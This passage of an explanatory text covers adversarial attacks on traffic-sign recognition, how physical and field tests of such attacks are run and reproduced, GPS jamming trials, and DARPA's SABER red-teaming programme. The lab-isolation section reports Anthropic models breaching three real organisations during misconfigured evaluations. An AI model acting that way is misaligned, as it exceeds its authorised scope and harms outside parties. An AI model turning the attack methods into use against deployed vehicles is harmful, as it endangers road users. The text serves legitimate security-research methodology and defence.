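Suppose a car has $n$ separate opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches. If an attack hides the sign at opportunity $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the opportunities are independent, a car that remembers every detection misses the sign with probability

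$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If its chance at each opportunity is $q_i$, then

$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

With five independent opportunities and a 50% chance at each, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time because it must work at all five, while the false sign succeeds about 97% of the time because it only has to work once. A success rate averaged over distances would be 50% for both.

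Wang and colleagues then rescored the three hiding attacks on six detectors that the attacks had not targeted. The average success rate was 39.1% when they averaged over distance bands, but only 12.6% when they took the memory into account.

However, spatial memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without it resisted all six combinations that the team tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled has spatial memory. Wang and colleagues call the memory one potential major factor and acknowledge that they can't fully explain results from closed software.

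### What ten passes can show

Repeated tests can also mislead if a car keeps a sign from an earlier run in memory, because a later run may then partly measure that memory instead of the attack. A false sign might seem to work ten times when the car had detected it only once.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested images that cars recognise as traffic signs but people don't. They tested one commercial car with an image meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another with an image meant to pass for a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove each car past its image ten times while an observer in the back watched the displays. After every pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared.

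The reported overall success rate is 97%, with ten runs for each scenario. Ten runs can't produce a rate of 97%, so the figure must combine several scenarios, and it doesn't show how the failures were distributed among them.

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes in ten runs is $p^{10}$. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ for which that chance is 2.5%:

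$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

| Successes | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% |

(These intervals are two-sided, so the upper limit after ten failures is slightly higher than the one-sided 26% calculated earlier for ten clean runs.)

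If an attack succeeds in all ten passes, that is good evidence that it works more often than not on that car in those conditions, but it doesn't show that the attack works almost every time. Ten passes are also too few to reliably distinguish a strong attack from a mediocre one, because the confidence intervals for nine successes and five successes overlap widely.

Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs probably wouldn't have changed their results, because all three runs of each combination agreed. That is too confident for any single combination because, as the table shows, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. Their overall finding is better supported. If each of the 28 unsuccessful combinations had a true success rate of 5%, there would be only about a 1% chance that all 84 independent runs would fail.

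More than three runs per sign would have been hard to arrange. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, because someone had to drive back to the start each time and change the signs by hand. At that pace, 30 runs per sign would take at least 20 hours per car. The team tested only on sunny afternoons between 1 pm and 4 pm, so the runs would take about seven afternoons, and the light might not match from day to day.

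Researchers who want to know how widespread a weakness is should usually test more car models rather than make more passes with the same ones. Thirty successes in 30 passes would raise the lower limit on the success rate for one car from 69% to 88%, but would not show whether other models are vulnerable. Ma and colleagues fooled both of the cars they tested, but even if those two had been a random sample, the lower limit on the share of vulnerable models would be only 16%.

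### Precautions and what they cost in realism

Wang and colleagues worked on an empty roof, kept to its 5 mph speed limit and made sure nobody could see the altered signs from a public road. The Sim-on-Wheels team closed off part of a shared test track with cones and tape. A safety driver sat at the wheel and a lookout stood outside the car. Most of these safety precautions also change the test.

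| Precaution | How it reduces the danger | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Closed site | Keeps the public away | Ordinary traffic, clutter and unpredictable people |
| Safety driver or pilot | Can take control when the software fails | The end of the failure, if the person steps in early |
| Stop switch | Halts the machine without relying on the software under attack | Everything that would have happened next |
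| Low speed | Shortens the stopping distance and softens any impact | Realistic timing, braking and tyre forces |
| Soft target | Lets a car hit a foam or inflatable figure without hurting anyone | Human movement, and sometimes a realistic appearance to radar or lidar |
| Tether | Stops a drone from flying away | Free movement, since the line adds weight and can pull on the drone |
| Shielded room | Keeps radio signals from reaching other people's equipment | Distance, natural reflections and room to drive or fly |
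| Scaled vehicle | Carries much less energy in a crash | Full-size weight, tyres, sensors and viewing height |

A stop switch has to suit the machine. Cutting the motors stops a wheeled robot but makes a drone fall, so a drone may need a controlled landing or a net. A robot arm holding a heavy object needs brakes that work without power.

Low speed can bias a test in either direction. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera recording ten frames a second captures about 220 images. At 25 mph, it captures about 45. In the 2022 simulator study, where the tracker's memory was short, the slowest speed helped the attacker. A car with spatial memory has more chances to detect and remember a sign at low speed, so an attack that tries to hide the sign is less likely to work. The low speed used for safety on the roof may therefore have contributed to the low success rate that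 Wang and colleagues measured. The same speed would make an attack that uses a false sign more likely to work.

Tests on scale-model vehicles distort timing. A 1:16 model moving at 1 metre per second covers as many of its own lengths each second as a full-size car at 16 metres per second (36 mph). But its camera and computer don't run 16 times faster to match, and its tyres don't grip like a full-size car's.

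#### A rule for ending the test

Before the first run, the team should decide what will end a test. Typical stopping conditions are a person entering the site, a lost radio link, or a machine leaving its permitted area. The team also needs a stopping condition for the attack itself, set early enough for someone to act on it. A safety driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop from 25 mph, but less than 3 metres from 5 mph.

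Suppose the rule is to override the driving software and brake if the car hasn't slowed down by the time it is 24 metres from an obstacle. The software might have braked hard a moment later and stopped in time, so the intervention doesn't prove that the car would have crashed. Counting such runs as crashes exaggerates the danger, and discarding them may hide the worst failures. Researchers should report them separately. With a soft target, they can let more runs continue to the end.

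### A real car among virtual pedestrians

Sim-on-Wheels avoids some of these compromises by using virtual pedestrians and obstacles instead of slowing or stopping the car, so a car that fails to brake drives through empty space.

In Sim-on-Wheels, Shen and colleagues tested a modular driving system and an end-to-end model that had learned braking from human driving. They used 40 variations of four scenarios.

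| Scenario | Collisions, modular system | Collisions, end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Another vehicle running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction | 96% | 58% |

In the hidden-pedestrian scenario, a human driver who watched the altered video on a screen in the car collided in 8% of runs. The collision was therefore usually avoidable, but both driving systems collided far more often than the human did.

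Several parts of the test are still simulated. The virtual people appear only in the camera images, so a lidar or radar would detect an empty road, and a system that compares several sensors might reject the people as errors. They follow paths that the researchers set in advance and can't jump out of the way. The computer records a collision when the car's outline overlaps a virtual object's. Nothing touches the car, so the tests can't show what an impact would do to it or to a person.

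The modular system also drove at only 2 metres per second. Sim-on-Wheels can capture a real skid, but those runs were too slow to put the tyres under much strain.

Inserting the images also takes time. It took 72 of the 388 milliseconds between image and command in the end-to-end system, and 98 of 455 in the modular one. Shen and colleagues call this an 18–21% increase, but those percentages are roughly the insertion's share of the total delay. Without the insertion, the delays would have been about 317 and 357 milliseconds, so it lengthened them by 23% and 28%.

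The end-to-end model often braked late, and the researchers suspected that the delay on the car differed from the delay in training. The test equipment may therefore have caused some of its collisions. Running the same system on an empty track with and without the insertion step would at least show how much the equipment slows its responses.

The team compared real obstacles with virtual copies in the same positions. The modular system stopped without a collision in both cases. However, the end points of the paired drives differed by an average of 1.09 metres, so a virtual near miss of half a metre does not show whether the system would have hit a real obstacle. The comparison covered only stationary objects, so the accuracy of the pedestrian results is uncertain.

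### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, drove it at 70 mph near St Louis. They used a weakness in the car's internet-connected entertainment system, not in any driving AI. The case is still relevant because they ran the test on a public highway, which raised the question of how much risk a demonstration can justify.

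Miller and Valasek remotely sprayed wiper fluid over the windscreen and disabled the transmission. Greenberg, who was driving, could no longer accelerate and had no hard shoulder to pull onto as a lorry approached from behind. He rolled down an exit ramp, restarted the car and found an empty lot where the experiment could continue safely, according to his account quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015).

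Critics objected that the Jeep test had endangered other drivers. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, argued that the team could have used a deserted car park or a test track, but thought the poor security of connected cars mattered more. Robert Graham, a security researcher, thought the risk was small and the benefits very large. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, warned researchers not to compromise public safety while trying to improve it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hackers hijack Jeep Cherokee*.

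The researchers replied that they had tested the attack on themselves first and had tested the most dangerous parts, steering and braking, only in the car park. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers*, they also argued that publicity was necessary. Valasek said nobody had cared when an earlier television programme showed a hacker disabling a car's brakes in a closed car park.

The timeline gives this argument some support. Miller and Valasek say they told Fiat Chrysler about their findings in October 2014. Levin (2015) reports in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* that the company had been in contact with them for about a year. It released a software update only days before the article, and owners had to install it from a memory stick or visit a mechanic. The company recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after the article appeared.

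The recall suggests that the publicity worked, but not that the test had to take place in traffic. The earlier television demonstration differed in other ways too. For example, its hacker stood near the car, while Miller and Valasek worked from miles away and could point to hundreds of thousands of vulnerable vehicles. They could have filmed the same remote attack on a closed track. Using a highway made the story more dramatic but added little technical evidence, and it put at risk drivers who hadn't agreed to take part.

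### False and jamming navigation signals

Tests of attacks on satellite navigation need more than a closed track, because radio signals can travel beyond its boundary. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a test transmitter can also disrupt aircraft, ships and phones outside the site.

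Most countries allow jamming transmissions only in very special circumstances, mainly for military exercises, according to *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the Norwegian authorities that organise the test event of the same name. The paper also describes jammers as illegal to use in most, if not all, countries, though anyone can buy them online. Permission to attack a particular drone doesn't include permission to transmit a jamming signal. Researchers without a licence for open-air tests can send the signal to the receiver through a cable or work in a shielded room, subject to local rules.

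Authorised ranges make larger tests possible. In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, with US government approval. The hovering drone began to descend, and a safety pilot took over before it could crash. Testing a receiver on a bench could not have shown this physical effect, and the remote range kept the risk to others low.

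Jammertest gives civilian groups a similar opportunity. It is held every September around Bleik, a village on the Norwegian island of Andøya. Mountains to the east shield the mainland from the jamming, and the nearest neighbour to the west is about 1,000 kilometres away across the sea. Vehicles can drive in a convoy with jammers, and aeroplanes, helicopters and drones can fly practice approaches at the local airport while the organisers jam their navigation.

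Participants attend daily safety briefings, and a dedicated radio station announces when each transmission starts and stops. These announcements make the test safer but less realistic, since a real attacker gives no warning. To test whether its operators would notice an attack, a team could keep the schedule from them, as long as a separate safety crew knows it.

The European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* reports that the Jammertest organisers want to knock out every receiver at some point. A failure there shows that a receiver has a limit, but not that it would fail under the weaker interference common elsewhere. The organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses, so outsiders learn only what participants choose to publish.

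The latest edition ran from 14 to 18 September 2026. On 16 September, five Galileo satellites transmitted a new encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers on Andøya used it to calculate their position. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* describes this as the first real-world positioning with a service designed to help receivers detect and reject false signals. The result is encouraging but limited to two hours and five satellites, and the service must still pass validation in 2027 before it becomes operational. The test also covered only the receivers. To show that the signal protects a drone, researchers would need to fly one that uses the signal and check whether the drone stays on course during an attack.

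## How a laboratory is built so that others can repeat its tests

Suppose a team reports that an altered stop sign makes a small automated car drive over the stop line. Repeating the test could mean that the same team gets the result again, that another team gets it with the first team's materials, or that another team gets it with its own car, software and sign. Researchers commonly call these repeatability, reproducibility and replicability, but definitions vary. *Zero-Interaction Security* (2019), a study of schemes that let devices recognise each other without any action by the user, uses "replicability" for running new code on the original data.

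| Aim | What the test demands | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | A way to return the car, track and lighting to the same starting state | The result wasn't a fluke of one run or one afternoon |
| Reproducibility | The original software, scenario, data and sign, and the original car or a close copy | The first team described and analysed its test correctly |
| Replicability | A claim precise enough to test on other equipment | The weakness isn't confined to one laboratory's set-up |

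A second team that reruns the analysis on the first team's recorded data should get exactly the same numbers. If it drives the car again, the numbers will probably differ, because batteries, tyres and lamps change. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), from FICS, a security institute at the University of Florida, similarly says of security research in general that perfect reproduction can be impossible in fields where results depend on time.

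A physical rerun therefore needs a tolerance. If two teams each make $n$ independent runs, and the true failure rate is $p$ for both, the difference between their measured rates has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If two teams each run a test ten times and the true rate is 70%, the difference between their measured rates has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. One team could report 80% and the other 50% without either having made a mistake. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points would take 168 runs per team.

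### How much researchers share

In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues looked for the code behind each attack and defence. Of 34 papers from security conferences, seven (20.6%) had released it, including only one of the 12 papers on sensor attacks. More than half of the papers from computer vision and machine-learning conferences had released their code.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to hardware rather than unwillingness to share. Most papers on sensor attacks appear at security conferences, and the attacks often need purpose-built equipment, which is harder to share than code. For comparison, they cite attacks on speech recognition, which mostly use sound and are easy to test digitally. Half of the security-conference papers on those attacks release code.

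Hardware is probably only part of the reason so few papers released code. Of the 22 papers left after excluding the 12 on sensor attacks, six (27%) released code, still far below the rate in computer vision and machine learning. The numbers are also small, so one more release would have doubled the share for sensor attacks.

The share is no higher among the reality-gap studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped in 2026. Of those studies, 20% reported any public material.

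Across security research as a whole, sharing of artefacts has risen steadily since 2000, though it has varied substantially between subfields. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to look for links to artefacts in nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences in that period. Recent changes in conference policy didn't consistently coincide with more sharing, although researchers did move their files to more stable hosting services.

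#### Whether the shared material works

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined machine learning papers from leading security conferences. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), the researchers spent more than eight person-years on nearly 750 papers from 2013 to 2022. They managed to run 46% of the artefacts, and 20% of the code repositories they tested produced the published results.

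Many conferences now have committees that test artefacts and award badges to those that work. Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in the availability of artefacts after leading conferences introduced these committees, but artefacts that had passed review worked more often. Some of that difference may arise because researchers with working code have more reason to submit it.

An artefact with a results-reproduced badge may still be hard to reuse. For *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried 97 artefacts that reviewers had already used to reproduce published results. They did not contact the original researchers and generally allowed an hour for each artefact. Ballon gives the counts in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*.

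| Condition | Artefacts remaining |
|---|---|
| Had passed review | 97 |
| Still available and complete | 85 |
| Needed no unusual hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Needed less than ten minutes of active effort | 23 |

Three artefacts that had worked during review were unusable four months later. The drop from 85 to 62 is the most relevant to a vehicle laboratory, because a test that needs a particular car would be excluded at the same stage, however well its researchers had documented it.

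USENIX Security, a leading conference, now requires researchers to share artefacts or justify withholding them. The statistics page *USENIX Security* lists 142 available artefacts for 2024, and reviewers reproduced the results of 99 of them. For 2025, it lists 394 available and 150 reproduced. The reproduced share fell from 70% to 38%. This doesn't show that quality fell, because the availability check was mandatory in 2025 and the results check was optional, so many of the 394 may never have had their results checked.

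Availability alone is also a low standard. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,892 artefacts from the four leading conferences and found that 504 had no source code.

### Preserving the software and the scenario

Software is the easiest part of a vehicle laboratory to preserve, but sharing the data and the name of the program isn't enough for others to repeat a test. For *Zero-Interaction Security*, researchers tried to reproduce five published schemes, none of which had public code or data. One of the original teams sent its data on request, but the researchers couldn't match its results with the same machine-learning tool, probably because the tool's default settings differed between versions. They rebuilt all five schemes from scratch.

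A versioned software image avoids this problem by storing the driving software, its libraries and their settings in one file. Roberts used containers, a common kind of image, on small cars in *Development of a cybersecurity evaluation test bed for autonomous self-driving vehicles* (2020). But a container relies on the host computer's operating-system kernel and graphics driver, and the camera and motor controller run their own firmware, so the team has to record these versions separately. It should also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the trained detector's file, so that others can confirm they have the same file.

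*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a practical minimum for a release: code with the exact version of every library, the exact training and test split, and a record of the computing environment and random seeds. It also recommends separating the code that reproduces a paper's results from any general-purpose library. That makes sense because the library will keep changing after publication.

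The scenario should be a human-readable text file that gives the starting position, speed, sign location and lighting. *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)* (Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation testbed with a preliminary interface to Scenic, a language for writing driving scenarios. A simulator can run such a file directly. On a physical track, people have to set out the scene by hand, so the file should give measurements from fixed marks on the floor.

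### Seeds, resets and repeated runs

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. If the simulator and driving software are otherwise deterministic, the same seed produces the same run, which helps engineers investigate a particular failure. Estimating a failure rate requires many different seeds, and the team should publish the full list. Because some simulators vary even with a fixed seed, the team should also run a few seeds twice and report whether the results match.

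Although a seed cannot control a real car, the team can use one to randomise the order of runs. If the team tested the unaltered sign all morning and the altered sign all afternoon, a weakening battery or a change in the light could explain any difference in the results.

Before each run, the team needs to return everything to its starting state. For a small car, this could mean checking the battery voltage, cleaning the wheels, placing the car on floor marks and measuring the sign's position. The team also needs to restart the software, because some cars store signs detected in earlier runs.

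The team should also take down the whole set-up and rebuild it on several days. Runs made after a single set-up all share its errors, such as a slightly crooked camera. If the team measures where the car stops in $s$ sessions of $r$ runs, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{sr}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between sessions and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation within a session. Suppose these are 6 cm and 3 cm. Thirty runs in one session give an average with a standard deviation of 6.0 cm, and even a thousand runs in that session would barely reduce it. Splitting the thirty runs into five sessions of six reduces it to 2.7 cm.

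### Clocks and logs

A testbed contains several clocks, for example in the car's camera, its control computer and an overhead camera that records its position. If the overhead camera's clock is wrong by 50 milliseconds, the recorded position of a car moving at 1 metre per second is wrong by 5 cm. For a full-size car at 25 mph, the error is 56 cm, which could put the recorded position on the wrong side of a stop line.

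The clocks need correcting throughout the day, because one that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 milliseconds in an hour. Computers can correct their clocks continuously over the network, and a flash of light that both cameras can see at the start and end of each run provides an independent check. The log should give the time when the camera captured each image, not when the image reached the computer, because the delay between the two can vary.

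Raw logs let a second team check the first team's choices, for example by applying a different detection threshold to the same images. *SentryBus* (2026), a study of tampering with the connection between a sensor chip and its processor, is a good model. Its planned release includes raw recordings, decoded versions, firmware, analysis scripts and a card describing the origin of the data. Each recording also comes with a count of the samples delivered. A similar count would help in a stop-sign test, because a frame the logger lost can look like one in which the detector missed the sign.

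### Describing the hardware and the attacker

Intrinsic camera calibration measures the focal length and lens distortion, and extrinsic calibration measures where the camera sits on the car and which way it points. A one-degree error in the camera's direction shifts the estimated position of a sign 2 metres away by about 3.5 cm. The team should calibrate before each session and keep every calibration file, since later runs may use different values.

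For custom hardware, Shen and colleagues recommend releasing the circuit diagram, the circuit-board layout, a parts list and the detailed experimental procedure. They cite Shin and colleagues, who listed such details on a website for their work on false lidar signals. Another group then reproduced the design and built on it, which shows, though only in one case, that custom hardware need not prevent reproduction.

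Shen and colleagues also want researchers to share the code for their models of sensor attacks, so that other teams can simulate the effects without building the equipment. Each model should include the range of effects the researchers measured and the distances at which they measured them. If a model contains only the best result, every simulation that uses it will represent an attacker who always performs that well.

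A test also needs controls, because a faulty measurement can be repeatable. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited artefacts from research that uses AI to confirm software vulnerabilities. In 20 of 30 checks, the test still reported the vulnerability after developers had fixed it. Seven of 19 harmless inputs also triggered a report. In a vehicle laboratory, the equivalent checks are runs with an unaltered sign and runs with a sign carrying an ordinary printed pattern of similar size. If the car crosses the line as often in these runs as in the attack runs, the attack isn't the cause.

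### A complete record for a small vehicle

The record below describes an invented experiment with a small car and a miniature stop sign.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 0.5 m/s, the car crosses the stop line more often with the altered sign than with an unaltered one |
| Threat model | The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and can change only the printed face of the sign |
| Car | Parts list with revision numbers, wiring diagram, tyre type and battery age |
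| Software | Image version 1.4.2, driver and firmware versions, checksum of the detector |
| Scenario | Text file: car starts 3.00 m before the line, sign stands 0.20 m to the right of the lane |
| Lighting | Two lamps of a named model, blinds closed, 500 lux at the sign |
| Calibration | Camera files from the start of each session and a check image from the end |
| Clocks | Largest error 8 milliseconds, or 4 mm at this speed |
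| Runs | Four sessions on different days, each with five runs per sign, in an order set by a published seed |
| Reset | Battery above 7.6 volts, car on floor marks, sign position measured, software restarted |
| Outcome | A crossing means that the front bumper is more than 10 mm past the line in the overhead images |
| Exclusions | Two runs with incomplete camera logs, repeated under a rule written beforehand |
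| Results | Altered sign: 4, 3, 3 and 3 crossings per session. Unaltered sign: 0, 1, 0 and 0 |
| Deviations | One lamp replaced after the second session |
| Files | Raw images, messages between software modules, motor commands, overhead video, analysis scripts |
| Withheld | Print file for the altered sign, with its checksum published |

The car crossed the line in 13 of 20 runs with the altered sign and 1 of 20 with the unaltered sign. If the sign made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 7,000 experiments. The results therefore support the claim. They don't show that the attack works more than half the time, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 41% to 85%.

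Another team that analyses the published files should count exactly 13 crossings with the altered sign and one in the comparison runs. If the team builds a copy of the car and gets ten crossings in 20 runs with the altered sign, the result is consistent with the original, since chance can easily produce a difference of 15 percentage points. If the team tests its own car and finds no effect, it can use the record to look for the reason, for example by switching to the original lamps and then to the original detector.

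The deviations and exclusions take little space but are easy to leave out. Without them, a reader who noticed a change after the second session could not connect it with the new lamp.

### What to withhold and how to check it

Some of the details that help another laboratory would also help an attacker. Publishing the print file for an altered sign may be harmless if the sign fools only an old research detector, but not if it works on cars already on the road. The design of a device that interferes with sensors raises the same concern. Researchers may also need to withhold a product's name until the manufacturer has had time to fix the weakness they found.

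The survey *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) releases its data, its prompts and source code for proof-of-concept attacks, but leaves out details that would make physical sensor attacks easier to reproduce. This seems to conflict with the advice from Shen and colleagues to publish circuit diagrams and parts lists. However, the survey involved no experiments on live vehicles, so readers can check its main results without the missing details. They would need such details to verify a paper whose main claim is that a new device can deceive a sensor, because a simulation that assumes the device works can't test that claim.

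The 2026 USENIX rules let authors withhold material for reasons such as licensing, confidentiality agreements or ethical concerns, including those about exploits for unpatched weaknesses. Authors must justify this when they submit the paper, and if reviewers disagree, the authors must share the material or face rejection. They must still release everything that isn't sensitive, and they can put the sensitive part in a permanent repository with restricted access.

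At least two committee members review each artefact in confidence, and they must not keep any part of it. They can award a badge for reproduced results even if the public never gets the files. Other leading conferences are less strict. IEEE S&P strongly encouraged sharing in 2026, and NDSS made it optional.

Reviewers can't test a car by downloading a file, but USENIX lets researchers offer access to special hardware as an artefact. A team could run a live test over video, with the reviewers choosing the order of the signs just beforehand and receiving the raw logs straight afterwards. This would make it hard for the team to select only the successful runs. The test would still cover only the original car, and later readers would have to trust the reviewers.

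If the team gives the print file to another laboratory two years later, that laboratory can use the published checksum in the example record to confirm that the file is the one the team committed to at publication. The checksum doesn't reveal the pattern.

### Four shared testbeds

With a shared testbed, another team can repeat a test on the same equipment instead of building a copy. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small but real treatment plant that belongs to iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the plant opened in 2015, has six stages and treats about 19 litres a minute. Researchers can inspect the control logic of its industrial controllers and load their own code. SWaT isn't an AI system by itself, but a team could use this access to add learned software and attack it.

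iTrust offers remote access during Singapore office hours to researchers, governments and companies. It also rents the plant out on site, and its price list charges private companies 18% more than outside research institutes. Recorded data are free. One dataset from 2015 covers 11 days, including four with attacks, and contains readings from 51 sensors and actuators during 41 attacks. Researchers can use it to compare methods of detecting attacks, but not to find out how the plant would respond to a new attack, because a recording can't react. They also have to manage with the existing documentation, since iTrust stopped answering questions about its datasets in July 2022.

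SPHERE, funded by the US National Science Foundation, is a much larger shared facility for security research. *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure* (Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson, 2024) describes plans for about 200 servers, 400 small embedded computers, 500 connected devices such as cameras and doorbells, and equipment that emulates a water plant, a power plant and a pipeline. Access is remote, and free for non-profit use. SPHERE will record what users do while they explore a system by hand, so they can turn a successful exploration into a script that others can run.

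Much of this was still under construction in March 2026, when SPHERE (2026) reported that about a third of the general-purpose computers and more than 100 connected devices were open to test users. The cyber-physical equipment was still in development. For vehicle research, a poster on SPHERE by Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues (2026) lists a simulation of a car's internal network among the environments already available.

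| Testbed | What is real | What is simulated or missing | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water, sensors and industrial controllers | The scale of a city plant | Researchers, governments and companies, remotely or on site |
| SPHERE | Computers and connected devices | Industrial processes, which SPHERE plans to emulate | Researchers and educators, remotely and free for non-profit use |
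| Ukkusuri and colleagues' vehicle testbed | Vehicle radios in one experiment | Cars, sensors, roads and traffic | Anyone, with the public software |
| Roberts's small cars | Cars, cameras, computers and model streets | Full-size vehicle physics and most of a car's electronics | Any group that builds a copy |

Ukkusuri and colleagues' testbed is the easiest to copy precisely, because nearly all of it is software. In one demonstration, it simulated 1,000 trips over ten minutes of traffic. But the team lists systematic validation across repeated runs as future work. A group that gets the same result from the same software has therefore confirmed little about real traffic.

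In 2020, researchers could use Roberts's testbed to test attacks on sensors, communications and computing hardware, but its small cars lacked the computing power to train and run neural networks on board. Newer embedded computers have probably eased this limit. The small cars also lack much of a full-size car's electronics, which are harder to add because they include many more kinds of component.

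If every group attacks the same shared water plant, such as SWaT, a quirk of that plant can appear in all their results. SWaT is well suited to checking whether another team gets the same result with the same materials, but a claim about water plants in general also needs to be tested on a second plant.

In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that badges haven't yet led to more reuse. They propose that researchers keep artefacts running on public infrastructure, where others can update and extend them. According to Ballon, the published version would be preserved alongside the newer ones. The figures on broken artefacts support the idea, although Mirkovic and Balenson work on SPHERE, which would benefit from it. Somebody would also have to pay for maintenance, which for a physical testbed includes replacing worn parts.

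### Keeping attacks inside the laboratory

A laboratory that runs attacks has to keep them away from other people's systems. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A team can't rely on an automated attacker to identify which computers belong to the test. The team has to check that the isolation works, because a setting that looks correct may not block anything.

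Security testbeds may not be isolated by default. SPHERE plans to give most experiments enough Internet access to download software. It offers broader access with automated monitoring for some riskier work, and full containment for the most dangerous. *CISAF* (2025), a method for assessing the risks of research facilities, uses SPHERE as its example and describes experiment computers that can reach the Internet freely. A team with an automated attacker should therefore request full containment.

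Full containment is much easier when the software image includes everything the driving software needs. If the software has to download a library every time it starts, the team will be tempted to open an outside connection. With a complete image, the car can run without one, and another laboratory can still start the software after the download site has closed.

Other people's artefacts also need to be isolated, because artefact review establishes whether code works but not whether it is safe to run. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* cites Rani and Rossow's study of 509 security artefacts. After removing false positives, they judged that 41.6% of the common findings from automated code checks were potential security concerns in practical use.

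To test the laboratory's isolation, a team can set up a harmless server outside it and try to reach that server from every computer inside, including the one on the car. The team should try each available route, such as cable, Wi-Fi and any mobile connection, while someone watches the server for traffic. They should repeat the test after every change to the network and add the result to the experiment record. If any request gets through, the automated attacker stays switched off until the team finds and closes the opening.

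## How a red-team campaign is run

A red team begins a campaign with an adversary's goal and permission to attack. The team then agrees on limits, studies the target, develops attacks, tries them on the real machine, revises them and writes a report. The main example is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. SABER's two exercises, one against a self-driving ground vehicle and one against a drone, are separate campaigns, each with its own goal.

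| Stage | What happens in SABER | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and authorisation | DARPA sets the goal, and the machines' owners agree to take part | On paper |
| Rules of engagement | The red team may do harm only through the AI components | On paper |
| Study of the target | The team receives general information and has to find out more | Documents, and possibly a stand-in system |
| Attack development | Contractors build and adapt attacks at their own sites | Simulation or a stand-in system |
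| Live trials | The team attacks the real machine for a week at a time | Real hardware in realistic surroundings |
| Revision | Contractors improve the attacks before the next trial | Simulation or a stand-in system |
| Report | The team documents its methods and lessons | On paper |

### Why DARPA wanted field trials

In its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA explains that it started the programme because researchers had demonstrated most attacks on AI with "pristine control" of the data and unrestricted access to the model, often without saying how an attacker would get that access. They also tended to test single images, although a real camera moves, the light and weather change, and the sensor processes the image before the model receives it.

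DARPA concludes that earlier results give an upper bound on how well these attacks work, and that nobody knows whether the attacks reach it in practice. Published attacks did poorly in the car-park tests, which supports this view and suggests that laboratory tests can overstate the danger. But the bound applies only to a particular attack. Attackers may improve on that attack, as Wang and colleagues did with published stop-sign attacks, so a field trial of an old attack can also understate the danger.

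Another reason for the programme is that researchers have concentrated on the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an attacker could also target a system's surroundings, sensors, data links or training data. SABER covers all of these. Its targets are ground and air systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*.

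### Goal and permission

In the ground exercise, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a vehicle navigating autonomously to a destination. In the drone exercise, it tries to reduce the share of missions the drone completes. Both are system-level goals, so fooling an object detector doesn't by itself achieve them.

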